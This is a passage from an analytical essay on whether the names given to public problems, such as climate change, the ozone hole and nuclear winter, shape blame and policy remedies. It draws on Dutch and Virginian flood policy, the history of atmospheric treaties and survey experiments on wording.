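The researchers wanted one announcement from before the rise in attention to climate change, one from its height and one from after its fall. To date these periods, they counted articles in the newspaper *NRC Handelsblad* that mentioned climate change, the greenhouse effect or global warming. The count was low in 1996, rose steeply after 2004 and fell after 2009, when errors in a United Nations climate report and a leak of climate scientists' emails had made the subject controversial. The researchers also checked coalition agreements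 and found that climate change had its own heading in the 2007 agreement but was absent from the next government's. They then read each text closely to see how it described the problem, its time horizon and who should decide.

| | Room for the River, 1996 | Delta Committee, 2008 | Delta Programme, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Climate change** | A secondary worry | The main reason to act | Never mentioned |
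| **Source of the danger** | Dikes, silt and building on floodplains | The changing climate | Rising seas and sinking soil, cause unstated |
| **Time horizon** | The present | 2050, 2100 and 2200 | Long, but continuous with the present |
| **Who decides** | Ministries, localities and interest groups, by informal agreement | Central government, under the prime minister | A commissioner working between government, business and citizens |
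| **Main measures** | More space for rivers, dikes as a last resort | Stronger dikes and other large works | Much the same as in 2008, spread over more time |

Two Dutch ministries presented Room for the River partly as a way to correct human mistakes. They explained that people had confined the rivers with embankments and built on the floodplains, so the remedy was to give the rivers back their space.

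The Delta Committee, an independent body that advised the government, called climate change and sea level rise "facts". It told the country to plan for a rise of 0.65 to 1.3 metres by 2100 and 2 to 4 metres by 2200, and to make the land behind the dikes at least ten times safer. It also wanted to keep the financing out of short-term politics. This was the announcement that emphasized climate change most, but it did not identify who was causing it. Vink and his co-authors point out that a danger from outside threatens everyone without anyone being blamed for it, which suited an appeal for national solidarity. In Stone's terms, the committee told something close to an accidental story about a problem that most scientists attribute to human activity.

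Two years later the ministry-run Delta Programme announced its plans with a reference to "Dutch level-headedness" and none to climate. It relied on the national weather institute's more moderate scenarios and talked about protecting prosperity, which fitted a country in an economic crisis. Climate science and the list of proposed measures had hardly changed in the meantime, although the programme was careful to promise neither too many measures nor too few, and neither too early nor too late.

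This counts against the view that a problem's name selects the remedy. Dikes remained part of the plan after the term "climate change" was dropped. The changes were in how fast the government would act and how much power it would centralise, which matter a good deal to a town waiting for a dike. The measures did shift between 1996 and 2008, from making room for rivers to building large works, which better fits the view that the name selects the remedy. But the Delta Committee also asked the government to finish the Room for the River projects soon, so the older remedy remained in use after the problem was reframed.

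The researchers studied only three announcements, which they picked to match the rise and fall in attention. They read what the government told the public but did not follow the arguments behind it, and they call their own explanation rather hypothetical. They also offer a simpler explanation, that an advisory committee can use dramatic figures to get a subject onto the agenda, while a programme that has to build things needs the consent of towns and regions, which such figures may frighten. In 2011 the scientist who had led the committee's study of extreme scenarios was still calling for dikes that could not breach, while the head of the Delta Programme argued for initiatives from below. Both might have said the same even if newspapers had been ignoring the climate.

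### The word "global"

The same word may also lead to different remedies in different countries. *Globe speak*, a 2008 magazine article by the sociologist Martin Albrow and two colleagues, Dicke and Selchow, compares water policy in Britain and the Netherlands. According to the article, the British in the nineteenth century managed water mainly for health and civilisation, and the Dutch mainly for national survival. Both treated it as a public good that the nation should provide.

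More recently, both governments began to describe water policy as "global". British policymakers meant the global economy, and used the word to argue for flexible markets and greater efficiency in the water sector. The Dutch used it for the management of whole river basins, which they presented as benefiting other countries too, and this helped the case for cooperation across borders.

Albrow and colleagues also argue that "global warming" implies that nobody is in control and that anything a single country does will be inadequate, while "climate change" leaves room for a government to identify which national industries emit most and choose incentives to reduce those emissions. They don't test this claim. They do quote a White House press secretary who in 2007 used the phrase "global means global" to argue that American action was costly unless China and India acted too, but a government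 that wants to wait for others can make that argument using either term.

Albrow and colleagues' own evidence on water also weakens the claim. If national habits decide what "global" means, it is hard to see why "global warming" should discourage national action everywhere. The Delta Committee centred its announcement on "climate change", and the national action it proposed was to strengthen the dikes. Nothing in the phrase led the committee to Dutch industry. Later survey experiments compare the two terms properly, but they measure public reactions, while Albrow and colleagues were writing about government choices.

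### Adaptation and mitigation

The terms "mitigation" and "adaptation" divide the remedies in both countries more reliably. Mitigation means reducing the emissions that warm the climate, and adaptation means adjusting to the effects. Art Dewulf, who worked on the Dutch study with Vink, reviewed the two as contrasting frames in 2013. They differ on much the same points as the greenhouse gas problem and the water problem, and also in who benefits. The benefits of mitigation are spread across the world, while a town that pays for a pump gets most of the benefit itself. People can also adapt without establishing who is to blame.

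Adaptation is easier to agree on for that reason, but politicians may then treat it as somebody else's job. Vink followed the Delta Programme's work on the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake, and found that presenting the issue as mainly technical led to what he calls a political bystander effect, after the psychologists' term for the tendency of onlookers to leave helping to others.

Virginia had chosen to focus on adaptation before it adopted the term "recurrent flooding". Laura McKay, who directed the state's coastal programmes, told the Norfolk newspaper that its coastal studies had first been about "climate change", then "sea level rise" and finally "coastal resilience". She said the studies differed slightly, but that political sensitivities also played a part. The change from "climate change" to "sea level rise" matters most for remedies, because it turned the studies towards an effect.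 Relative sea-level rise also includes sinking land, which a carbon price can't stop. While the 2012 resolution was still before the legislature, the Chesapeake Climate Action Network described it as a request to list what the region had done about sea level rise and what more it could do. The resolution contained no proposal to cut emissions, so Stolle's amendment did not remove one.

A proposal of that kind would have had poor prospects anyway. The Republican governor, Bob McDonnell, had shelved his predecessor's climate plan, and his attorney general had tried to stop the federal government from regulating greenhouse gases. Stolle thought it "absolute hubris" to suppose that people could stop climate change. He had ruled out the remedy before he objected to the name, so at least in his case, the view of the remedy shaped the choice of name. In 2012 the political majority would probably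 have kept emissions out under any title. A different majority put a price on carbon eight years later, after "recurrent flooding" had become the normal official term, which suggests that the neutral name did little lasting harm to efforts to cut emissions. It doesn't show whether a louder argument about climate in 2012 would have brought the carbon price sooner or prevented the study.

The name may also have narrowed the discussion in a smaller way. Jim Redick, who co-chaired a state panel on the subject, summarised its approach in *General Assembly Study Committee* as "Acceptance of the issue; not asking 'why'". That approach is sensible for organising an evacuation but riskier for deciding how high to build, because "recurrent" suggests a flood that keeps returning to the same height, and engineers need to know why the flooding happens to see that the next flood may be higher. Mitchell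 and colleagues avoided this mistake by including forecasts of sea level rise in a study whose title didn't mention it.

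## Historical comparison of the ozone hole, nuclear winter and the greenhouse effect

In Virginia and the Netherlands, officials changed the words for a danger that stayed much the same. Another way to test the effect of a name is to compare different dangers that all acquired memorable names. Governments responded very differently to three threats to the atmosphere that acquired such names in the twentieth century. Less than two years after the term "ozone hole" first appeared in newspapers, two dozen countries agreed to cut the chemicals that destroy ozone. No treaty has dealt with nuclear winter. Scientists had been writing about a "greenhouse effect" for ninety years before any group of countries accepted binding limits on greenhouse gases.

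| Danger | Science | Phrase | Height of attention | Binding limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Theory 1974, Antarctic finding 1985 | "Ozone hole", 1985 | About 1987 to 1992 | American spray-can ban 1978, Montreal Protocol 1987 |
| Nuclear winter | 1982–83 | "Nuclear winter", 1983 | 1983–84 | None |
| Greenhouse warming | First estimate 1896, Charney report 1979 | "Greenhouse effect", 1907 | First peak in summer 1988 | Kyoto Protocol 1997, for rich countries only |

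The dates for attention are rough because they rest on different kinds of evidence, but the phrase "ozone hole" came before the treaty, as one would expect if it helped. However, the ozone issue began well before 1985.

### Spray cans, a hole and a treaty

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners, would destroy this ozone. Many Americans stopped buying sprays, and in 1978 the federal government banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans, the use of CFCs that people could most easily do without. Factories could still make CFCs for refrigerators and air conditioners, although a popular history, *Discovery of Antarctic ozone hole announced*, describes the 1978 measure as a ban on producing them.

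Nobody had seen a hole by then. People spoke of an ozone "shield", and models then predicted only limited damage to it, according to *Power of Publication*, a timeline from the publisher of *Nature*. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone over their Halley station was falling steeply every October. By 1984 the layer there was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. Shanklin at first thought the loss might be limited to Antarctica and "only of scientific interest", as he recalls in UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*.

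Rowland coined the phrase "ozone hole". RealClimate (2017), a blog by climate scientists, traces its first public use to a *New York Times* article of November 1985, which also printed one of NASA's satellite maps. NASA Earth Observatory explains that scientists use "hole" as a metaphor for the area where ozone drops below 220 Dobson units, the historical minimum. Some ozone remains there, and at the deepest point in 2008 about 100 units were left.

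The British team had worked hard on its own pictures. Grevsmühl (2017), in *A visual history of the ozone hole*, reports that Farman wanted even a lay reader to see the point at a glance, and that the published graph had a shorter time axis than an early draft, which made the decline look steeper. Scientists reacted promptly, but few news outlets did. Grevsmühl's explanation is that a graph from one station could only show a local event, whereas NASA's maps showed the whole southern hemisphere. In an earlier chapter, *The Creation of Global Imaginaries*, he credits the maps and the new metaphor together for the attention. This is decent evidence that presentation raised attention, but the picture and the phrase reached the public in the same article, so separating their effects would take an experiment.

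In September 1987 the countries meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It is unclear how much the ozone hole influenced them. The British paper had plotted rising CFC levels against falling ozone, a link that Grevsmühl calls reasonable but speculative for Antarctica at the time. Scientists suggested the crucial role of polar clouds only in 1986, and NASA's expeditions confirmed it later. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote afterwards that the delegates had deliberately set the Antarctic finding aside because nobody had established its cause. The political scientist Karen Litfin thinks it still shaped their sense of the danger. Both may be right, since delegates could keep the finding out of the negotiations and still worry about it.

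Much of the public alarm came after the treaty. In late November 1987, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* put a black hole in a blue sky on its cover, next to a giant spray can. Only then did the German public grasp how serious the situation was, according to Schröder in *How is the hole in the ozone layer?* American journalists were still raising the alarm years later, with Time warning in *The ozone vanishes and not just over the South Pole* that "danger is shining through the sky". In June 1992, Reason's sceptical article *The Hole Story* cited a poll in which 94% of Americans had heard that the ozone shield was thinning. Governments tightened the protocol in London in 1990, in Copenhagen in 1992 and several more times after that, according to NOAA's official timeline. The phrase "ozone hole" and public alarm therefore more plausibly explain the later, stricter limits than the original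 agreement, although the scientific case had also become much stronger by 1990.

### Nuclear winter

In 1982 Paul Crutzen, who had also done important work on ozone, and John Birks calculated that fires after a nuclear war would block out sunlight and almost eliminate farming in the northern hemisphere. Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues modelled the cooling the next year, and Turco named it "nuclear winter". Sagan warned of "a real danger of the extinction of humanity". Norman Cousins, an American editor, had already described how nitric oxides from nuclear explosions could destroy the ozone shield, and reported a warning by the defence official Fred Iklé about what too many "punctures" would do to the food chain.

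The phrase "nuclear winter" is at least as good as "ozone hole". It gives the cause and the effect in two words, everybody knows what winter is, and it implies that a country that starts the war will freeze along with the rest. Yet no government agreed to keep its arsenal small enough to avoid such a winter. In 1986 two climate scientists, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, used a better model and found much milder cooling, and people began to talk about a "nuclear autumn" instead.

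The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in December 1987 to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, and Mikhail Gorbachev said that models of nuclear winter had encouraged him to act. His account deserves some weight, but he gave it many years afterwards. The treaty also left both countries with thousands of long-range warheads, easily enough to start the fires that Crutzen and Birks described. It was a sensible remedy for a dispute about missiles in Europe, but preventing nuclear winter required deep cuts in the total number of warheads, and neither side had a substitute for deterrence that it trusted.

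### How the imagery reached Toronto

Bentley Allan, the political scientist who wrote *Second Only to Nuclear War*, thinks the nuclear winter debate mattered mainly for climate change. He wants to explain why governments started to pay attention to climate change when they did. In 1979 a committee under the meteorologist Jules Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 3°C, give or take 1.5°C, and the estimate was the same in 1988. The main uncertainties about how bad climate change would be, and how soon, were still there when governments took notice, which conflicts with the usual scholarly view that scientists put it on the agenda by reducing uncertainty.

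In 1983 two American reports drew on much the same science but disagreed about how well people could adapt to a changing climate. The economist Thomas Schelling, writing for a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, argued that people had always adjusted to new climates and that rich countries would manage again. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) argued that changes nobody had anticipated could be "catastrophic". A better temperature forecast would not have ended this disagreement. In West Germany, the Physical Society warned of a "climate catastrophe" in 1986, and a parliamentary commission set up the following year recommended cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 30%.

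Scientists and officials who met in Toronto in June 1988 declared that humanity was conducting an experiment on the atmosphere whose consequences could be "second only to a global nuclear war". They called the changes a major threat to international security and listed hunger, conflict and extinctions among the results. This was a very large claim, since by recent estimates cited in Kemp's *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, a full-scale nuclear war could cause more than five billion casualties. In Allan's view, they could use such language because disputes over supersonic aircraft, the ozone layer and nuclear winter had accustomed people to the idea that technology could wreck the atmosphere. Those disputes had also given scientists practice in presenting an environmental problem as a matter of survival.

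Climate scientists borrowed a remedy as well as an image when, at a meeting in Villach, Austria, in 1985, they called for a treaty modelled on the ozone convention that governments had signed in Vienna that spring. Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* describes an argument by Steve Rayner and Gwyn Prins that climate policy grew out of "summitry", a preference for central, global negotiations that dates partly from Cold War nuclear diplomacy. An old frame seems to have influenced the Villach scientists' choice of remedy, since they could have asked for research money or national fuel taxes instead.

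Allan credits the Toronto conference with prompting governments to create the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 and the United Nations climate convention in 1992. As evidence, he traces the conference's language through later statements. In September 1988 Margaret Thatcher told the Royal Society that humanity might be conducting an "experiment" with the climate. A European Commission paper that November quoted the Toronto statement at length, and in December the UN General Assembly used similar terms when it endorsed the IPCC. But the conference had also recommended a 20% cut in emissions by 2005, which did not happen. Allan concludes that portraying climate change as an existential threat raised awareness and produced institutions but not strong action, and he doubts that continuing to do so will work better.

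Wording repeated from one document to the next is stronger evidence than a frame found in a single text, because it shows that officials had read the statement and thought it worth repeating. But they might have created the same institutions without it. By Allan's own account, the Reagan administration was already supporting an intergovernmental panel before Toronto. The Department of Energy had dismissed the Villach report because government officials had not prepared it, and a government-led panel was the compromise, so the IPCC arose at least partly from a bureaucratic dispute.

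The summer of 1988 was the hottest and driest in the United States since the 1930s, and the climate modeller James Hansen testified to Congress during it. According to the sociologist Sheldon Ungar (1992), in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, scientists' claims about warming had attracted little public attention until that drought, and people became less receptive as their concern about the drought faded. Corbett (2004) cites a study by Allan Mazur and Jinling Lee that also traces heavy coverage of ozone holes and global warming to prominent news events. For the American public, the drought was probably the focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible harm that draws attention to a problem. The Toronto phrase more plausibly influenced officials in Brussels and New York, who repeated it.

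### A shield, a ray and a spray can

Ungar then asked why the ozone hole had engaged the public so much more than global warming. In *Bringing the issue back in* (1998), he points out that campaigners and scientists had made more public claims about warming than about ozone, so a lack of effort does not explain the difference. His explanation, developed in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*, is that ozone came with "bridging metaphors", familiar images that let people understand a technical idea without learning the science.

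The main metaphor for ozone loss is penetration. Lethal rays strike the earth, a shield keeps them out, and now the shield has a hole. Ungar says this idea was familiar to anyone who had watched the Starship Enterprise under fire. (The passage is quoted at length in The New American's *Ozone hole again in the news but minus the alarmism*, a partisan article that uses it to mock climate campaigners.) Ozone loss also produced what he calls a "hot crisis", an immediate and concrete risk that people could connect to daily life. The harm was skin cancer, which readers could get themselves. The atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon makes the same point in Science News' *Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss*. The cause was familiar too, because people kept aerosol cans in their bathrooms. *Der Spiegel*'s cover showed the cause and the damage with just two objects, and the remedy was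 easy to guess.

The greenhouse is a familiar object too, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. The name "greenhouse effect" also describes a mechanism and leaves out the harm. The comparison goes back to the 1820s, when the French physicist Joseph Fourier likened the atmosphere to a box under glass. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and John Henry Poynting was using the phrase "greenhouse effect" by 1907. These scientists were trying to explain the earth's warmth, not to warn anybody. Gardeners build greenhouses on purpose, and without the natural greenhouse effect most of the planet would be frozen. When Hansen told reporters in 1988 that "the greenhouse effect is here", he meant the extra warming from pollution, but the effect itself had existed for billions of years.

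The term "greenhouse effect" also doesn't name anything in particular for people to stop using. "Global warming", which the geochemist Wallace Broecker used in the title of a 1975 paper, at least describes a change for the worse, though warming may sound welcome to readers in cold places.

There is some evidence that the ozone hole was so easy to grasp that people also used it to explain climate change. The Open University's teaching material on British press coverage notes that about four in ten newspaper articles on climate change mentioned greenhouse gases, but journalists rarely explained the greenhouse effect. When researchers gave people a list of possible causes of climate change, many chose the hole in the ozone layer, although the press had not claimed this. Mètode's *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* describes the same belief in Spain, which it considers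 widespread, that extra sunlight comes in through the hole and heats the planet. This belief gives people a clear cause but the wrong remedy, because the planet would keep warming even if CFC sprays were eliminated.

Not everyone who knew the phrase took it seriously. In *Wolf!*, an editorial note for oceanographers, Brooks complained that the public talked about the ozone hole "in airplanes and back yards" but apparently discounted its significance. Some wondered why they should worry about too little ozone over Antarctica when Los Angeles had too much. Others noticed that even pessimistic forecasts would only raise ultraviolet levels at high latitudes to those on the equator. This is one editor's impression, but it illustrates that people can tell a pollster they have heard of a problem without caring about it.

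The main weakness in Ungar's explanation is that he already knew how both cases had turned out. Ozone had a better metaphor than global warming, but it also had a more frightening harm and a cheaper remedy, and two cases aren't enough to show which of these differences explains the outcomes. He argued in *Social Scares and Global Warming* (1995) that the factors behind the ozone agreements were unlikely to carry over to warming, and that it might take extreme events to bring about large cuts in emissions.

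### Costs and substitutes

Many economists and lawyers think governments acted more readily on ozone than on greenhouse gases almost entirely because the remedy was cheaper. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, opens with two Republican presidents, Ronald Reagan, who was "pleased to sign" the ratification of the Montreal Protocol after the Senate approved it unanimously, and George W. Bush, who opposed the Kyoto Protocol because it "would cause serious harm to the U.S. economy". According to Sunstein, American governments weighed each agreement's costs and benefits to the country and reached very different results.

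The economist Scott Barrett makes a similar argument in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), using a 1988 EPA estimate that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of roughly $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths. The country would have gained more than $1 trillion even if no other country had cut CFCs. The Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, would have cost the United States $325 billion for benefits of $12 billion, according to estimates by William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that Sunstein uses.

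A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, had spent years looking into alternatives and had substitutes close at hand, according to The New Republic's *What the ozone scare can and can't teach us*, and consumers barely had to change how they lived. *The Skeptics vs. the Ozone Hole* describes an organised campaign to dispute the link between CFCs and ozone loss, and finds many of the same techniques in later climate disputes. But the doubters were in a weaker position once the main producer could sell something else. By contrast, cutting carbon dioxide would affect "virtually every aspect of economic activity", according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010).

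The best evidence for this view is a comparison of two countries. Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, summarise Sunstein's observation that the United States led on ozone and held back on greenhouse gases, while Britain did the opposite. Both publics read about an "ozone hole" and a "greenhouse effect" in English, and British scientists had discovered the hole over Antarctica. If the phrases had decided policy, the two governments should have adopted similar policies.

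The economic account also has weaknesses. Daniel Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, denies that anyone can meaningfully apply cost-benefit analysis to climate change, and the Kyoto estimate does depend heavily on how much one values harm to people a century from now. The account also oddly treats costs as fixed. Few firms will sell a more expensive substitute until a law or a boycott makes the original unattractive, so public alarm can help create the cheap remedy that later seems to explain the outcome. The American spray-can ban probably had some of this effect. By the mid-1980s American CFC producers had lost most of their aerosol market and feared further rules at home, so they preferred limits that would also bind their European competitors. A lethal harm will also usually count in both explanations. Ungar says skin cancer made the danger vivid, and skin cancer also dominates the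 benefits in the EPA's analysis.

CFCs also trap heat, and Hakai Magazine reports a study which found that ozone-depleting substances caused 30% of the rise in global temperature between 1955 and 2005. By cutting them, the Montreal Protocol became one of the most effective climate measures ever adopted, though it was presented as a way to protect the ozone layer. This does not show that the name made the difference, because replacing a CFC costs the same whatever the problem is called, and skin cancer gave governments a reason to act on these gases that they lacked for carbon dioxide.

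Many firms replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do almost no damage to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments meeting in Kigali amended the Montreal Protocol to phase down HFCs, purely for the sake of the climate. The United States Senate, which never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with the support of American manufacturers who had newer chemicals to sell. No metaphor helped the amendment pass, and few voters could have said what an HFC was. The venue may well have helped, as Baumgartner and Jones would expect, because the ozone treaty already had its own experts and a fund for poorer countries.

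### Whose greenhouse gases?

Bush also objected that Kyoto exempted 80% of the world, including China and India, though Sunstein's quotation replaces this complaint with an ellipsis. The complaint belongs to an older argument about responsibility, in which the vocabulary of the greenhouse did play a part.

The term "greenhouse gas" groups substances by what they do in the atmosphere, regardless of who emits them or why. An analyst can convert methane from a flooded rice field and carbon dioxide from a sports car to a common unit and add them up by country. The World Resources Institute in Washington did so in 1990 and found Brazil, China and India among the five largest contributors. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi replied in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991), objecting to putting the survival of poor farmers on a par with the luxuries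 of rich drivers. They also divided the capacity of oceans and forests to absorb these gases equally among the world's people, and by that measure India and China had not exceeded their share.

The Washington and Delhi calculations covered the same emissions, but the first treated the atmosphere as a common problem to which each country contributed, and the second treated it as common property that some countries had overused. The word "global" suits the first view better, because a global problem seems to call for action by every country, starting with those that emit most today. Negotiators wrote the disagreement into the 1992 convention, which gives countries "common but differentiated responsibilities". The Kyoto Protocol then set binding targets only for rich countries, although the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 five months earlier against any agreement that did this without also committing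 developing countries to limits.

Using documents and interviews with negotiators, Vlassopoulos (2012) finds in *Competing definition of climate change and the post-Kyoto negotiations* that climate change was first defined as a problem of environmental damage and later also as one of development, migration and security, each with its own responsible parties and solutions. Her broader claim that policy can't follow until people settle on a definition seems too strong, because the Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own target, which allowed governments to proceed without agreeing on who was to blame.

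The ozone agreement shows that countries can face a shared danger without deadlock over blame. As with greenhouse gases, rich countries had emitted most of the CFCs, and China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol for that reason. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 rich countries agreed to pay for the switch through a fund. China and India then joined. The dispute was easier to settle than the one over greenhouse gases because the sum was small. The word "global" described both problems equally well, and British and Dutch officials have drawn quite different lessons from the same word in water policy.

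### What is left for the phrase

Ozone had a vivid phrase and an affordable remedy, while greenhouse warming had a dull phrase and a very expensive remedy. Comparing those two will therefore never separate Ungar's explanation from Sunstein's. Nuclear winter and the HFCs are more useful, since in each of them the two explanations predict different outcomes:

| | Affordable remedy | Very costly remedy |
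|---|---|---|
| **Vivid phrase** | Ozone hole: strong treaty | Nuclear winter: no treaty |
| **No vivid phrase** | HFCs: binding amendment | Greenhouse warming: partial limits, late |

Both cases favour the economists, but one example in each cell is weak evidence for a general rule. Giving up warheads also involves security fears that dollar estimates don't capture, and the HFC amendment needed a treaty that might have been weaker if nobody had heard of the ozone hole.

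The table is still enough to reject two strong claims. A vivid phrase isn't enough to produce a binding agreement, because "nuclear winter" didn't produce one. The phrase "ozone hole" wasn't necessary for governments to restrict CFCs either, because the United States banned most CFC sprays seven years before anyone used the phrase in public. The phrase may still have brought the agreement forward or made it stricter. Governments agreed in 1987 to halve CFCs and in 1990 to phase them out, which was very fast by the standards of environmental diplomacy. Robert Watson, who led several of the ozone assessments, told Science News that nobody was likely to see such a change on any other issue. Cheap substitutes explain why governments were willing to act, but they don't explain the speed nearly as well. New science, industry's change of position and public fear all came within about three years,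 and the historical record doesn't show how much longer the same governments would have taken to ban CFCs if the problem had been called "seasonal stratospheric depletion" instead.

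## Experiments on the wording of public problems

Researchers can change a few words in a question or a news report and see whether people's answers change, which they can't do for historical cases such as the naming of the ozone hole in the 1980s. These experiments test claims about blame and remedies better than claims about attention, because anyone answering a question about a problem is already paying attention to it. Researchers usually measure belief and concern instead.

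### Global warming, climate change and climate crisis

*"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?* (Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz, 2011) reports an experiment on 2,261 members of an American online panel in spring 2009. Half of them read that the world's temperature may have been "going up", which people sometimes call "global warming". The other half read that it may have been "changing", which people sometimes call "climate change". When asked whether they thought this had been happening, 67.7% of the first group and 74.0% of the second leaned towards saying it had.

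Republicans accounted for most of the difference. Of them, 60.2% believed in "climate change" but only 44.0% believed in "global warming", while Democrats gave nearly the same answer to both, at 86.4% and 86.9%. The measured gap between the parties was therefore 26 points when the question used "climate change" and 43 points when it used "global warming".

Schuldt and colleagues suggest that a cold winter seems to contradict "warming" but can't contradict "change". They add that "global warming" has stronger connotations of human causation, which many conservatives doubted. But their question varied two things at once, the label and the description of the temperature. A survey in October 2016 removed the description and asked only whether "global warming" or "climate change" was really happening. The gap among Republicans was smaller but still there:

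| Survey | People | Everyone: "climate change" / "global warming" | Republicans: "climate change" / "global warming" |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2009 | 2,261 | 74.0% / 67.7% | 60.2% / 44.0% |
| United States, 2012 | 2,041 | 69.9% / 62.0% | 59.1% / 46.2% |
| United States, 2016 | 1,450 | 85.8% / 80.9% | 74.4% / 65.5% |
| United States, Britain and Australia, published 2020 | 5,717 | 88.8% / 88.0% | No separate effect on conservatives |

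The last row shows an attempt by Soutter and Mõttus to repeat the 2009 experiment, described in The Psychologist, which found no significant difference in any of the three countries. In telephone interviews across 30 European countries in 2021, belief was slightly higher when the question used "climate change", but people were no more worried, and voters on the left and right reacted in much the same way. So the effect on belief is probably real among American Republicans, though it may be fading, and there is little sign of a similar partisan split in other countries.

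People can believe that a problem exists without thinking it serious, and surveys disagree on whether the name affects how seriously they take it. In one American survey, Republicans rated "climate change" as more serious than "global warming" and Democrats did the reverse, so the sample as a whole rated the two equally. Gallup found almost no difference in 2014, when 15% called global warming a crisis and 13% said the same of climate change. In another national experiment that year, "global warming" was associated with stronger feelings and more support for action.

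Professional advice on wording has not been much more reliable. In 2002 the Republican strategist Frank Luntz advised the Bush administration to say "climate change" because it sounded less frightening than "global warming". The term was already in the title of the 1992 UN climate convention, although *Calling it the 'climate crisis' doesn't spur more action* (Young, 2025) implies that Luntz invented it. Yet Republicans found "climate change" more believable and more serious than "global warming". By 2010 most conservative think tanks were ignoring Luntz's advice. Schuldt and colleagues searched their websites and found that 9 of 12 used "global warming" on more pages than "climate change", while 10 of 14 liberal think tanks did the opposite.

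In 2019 *The Guardian* told its writers to prefer "climate emergency" or "climate crisis" because it thought "climate change" sounded too gentle. *Should We Change the Term We Use for "Climate Change"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra, 2024) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 5,137 Americans one of five terms. The two older names, "climate change" and "global warming", caused the most concern. "Climate crisis" and "climate emergency" came next, with no sign that they conveyed more urgency, and "climate justice" came last, generally even among Democrats. People who did not know a term tended to express less concern and less support for policy. Unfamiliarity may therefore explain why the stronger terms did no better, though this evidence is only correlational.

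In *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action*, Goldwert, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested ten terms, including "global heating", "carbon pollution" and "global boiling". They ran one experiment in 63 countries and another in the United States, with 6,132 people altogether. About 74% of participants in the 63-country experiment and 57% in the American one were willing to act, whichever term they read. According to Young, the American experiment also found no effect on concern or on support for measures such as carbon taxes. With a sample this large, a difference big enough to matter to a campaign would probably have shown up.

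Advocates still make confident claims about individual words. FrameWorks Institute's *Climate Change and Environment* recommends "heat-trapping gas" as more accessible and effective than "greenhouse gas". The new phrase would fix one weakness of the greenhouse metaphor, which does not convey harm, but the page gives no figures to support the recommendation. People may well understand the phrase better without changing their opinions.

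### Who gets the blame

Shanto Iyengar's television experiments are still the standard evidence that presentation can shift blame. In the experiments collected in his 1991 book *Is Anyone Responsible?*, people watched either "episodic" news stories, which covered an issue through a single case such as one family in poverty, or "thematic" stories, which covered general trends and conditions. Viewers of episodic stories about poverty tended to hold poor people responsible for their own poverty, while viewers of thematic stories more often blamed society or the government. But most people blamed society for unemployment whichever kind of story they watched, presumably because they had already made up their minds.

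Later researchers applied the distinction to climate change. Wolters, Jones and Duvall, in *A Narrative Policy Framework Solution to Understanding Climate Change Framing Research*, review an experiment by Hart in which people read about polar bears. Those who read about the bear population became more supportive of cutting emissions, but reading about one bear had little or no effect.

Naming a culprit can also backfire. In an experiment by Jang, which Wolters and colleagues also describe, some Americans read that the United States contributed most to climate change and others that China did. Those who read about China were more likely to attribute climate change to people, while those who read about their own country were more likely to attribute it to nature. In Stone's terms, blaming their own country made readers more likely to see the problem as accidental rather than inadvertent. Blaming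 an audience for a harm, or blaming a group it belongs to, is likely to provoke some of the same response.

Traffic deaths are a good test of Stone's theory because the usual word for a collision, "accident", already contains a causal story. In 2019 Tara Goddard and colleagues gave 999 people one of three news reports about a driver hitting a pedestrian. The first focused on the pedestrian. The second made the driver the subject of the sentences, and its readers blamed the pedestrian less and the driver more. The third added context about other crashes and the road, and its readers were more likely to blame other factors and to support making streets safer for pedestrians.

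Both the blame and the remedy changed in this experiment, which few others have shown. But the reports differed in grammar, focus and the facts they included, so the results don't show that replacing "accident" with "crash" would have the same effect. They suggest that the rest of a report matters at least as much as the name. For example, an article with "crash" in the headline could still focus on the pedestrian's dark clothing.

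Responsibility for gambling harm is also contested. Industry slogans such as "gamble responsibly" imply that the gambler is at fault, and some campaigners want to replace them with messages that blame the product. Spicer, Peixoto De Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *'Gambling products are designed to be addictive'*, showed ten such messages to 4,094 gamblers in Britain. The message in their title drew the most positive comments. Participants generally believed the messages and rated them more favourably when they appeared later in the experiment, which may mean that repetition helps.

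This experiment mainly measured approval of the messages, and people can approve of a message without changing whom they blame. Many participants still wrote that gambling was a matter of personal responsibility. An audience can accept what Stone calls an intentional story, which identifies a culprit, and still hold others responsible. For example, a person can believe that a company designed a machine to be addictive and also that adults should leave it alone.

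### Crime as a beast or a virus

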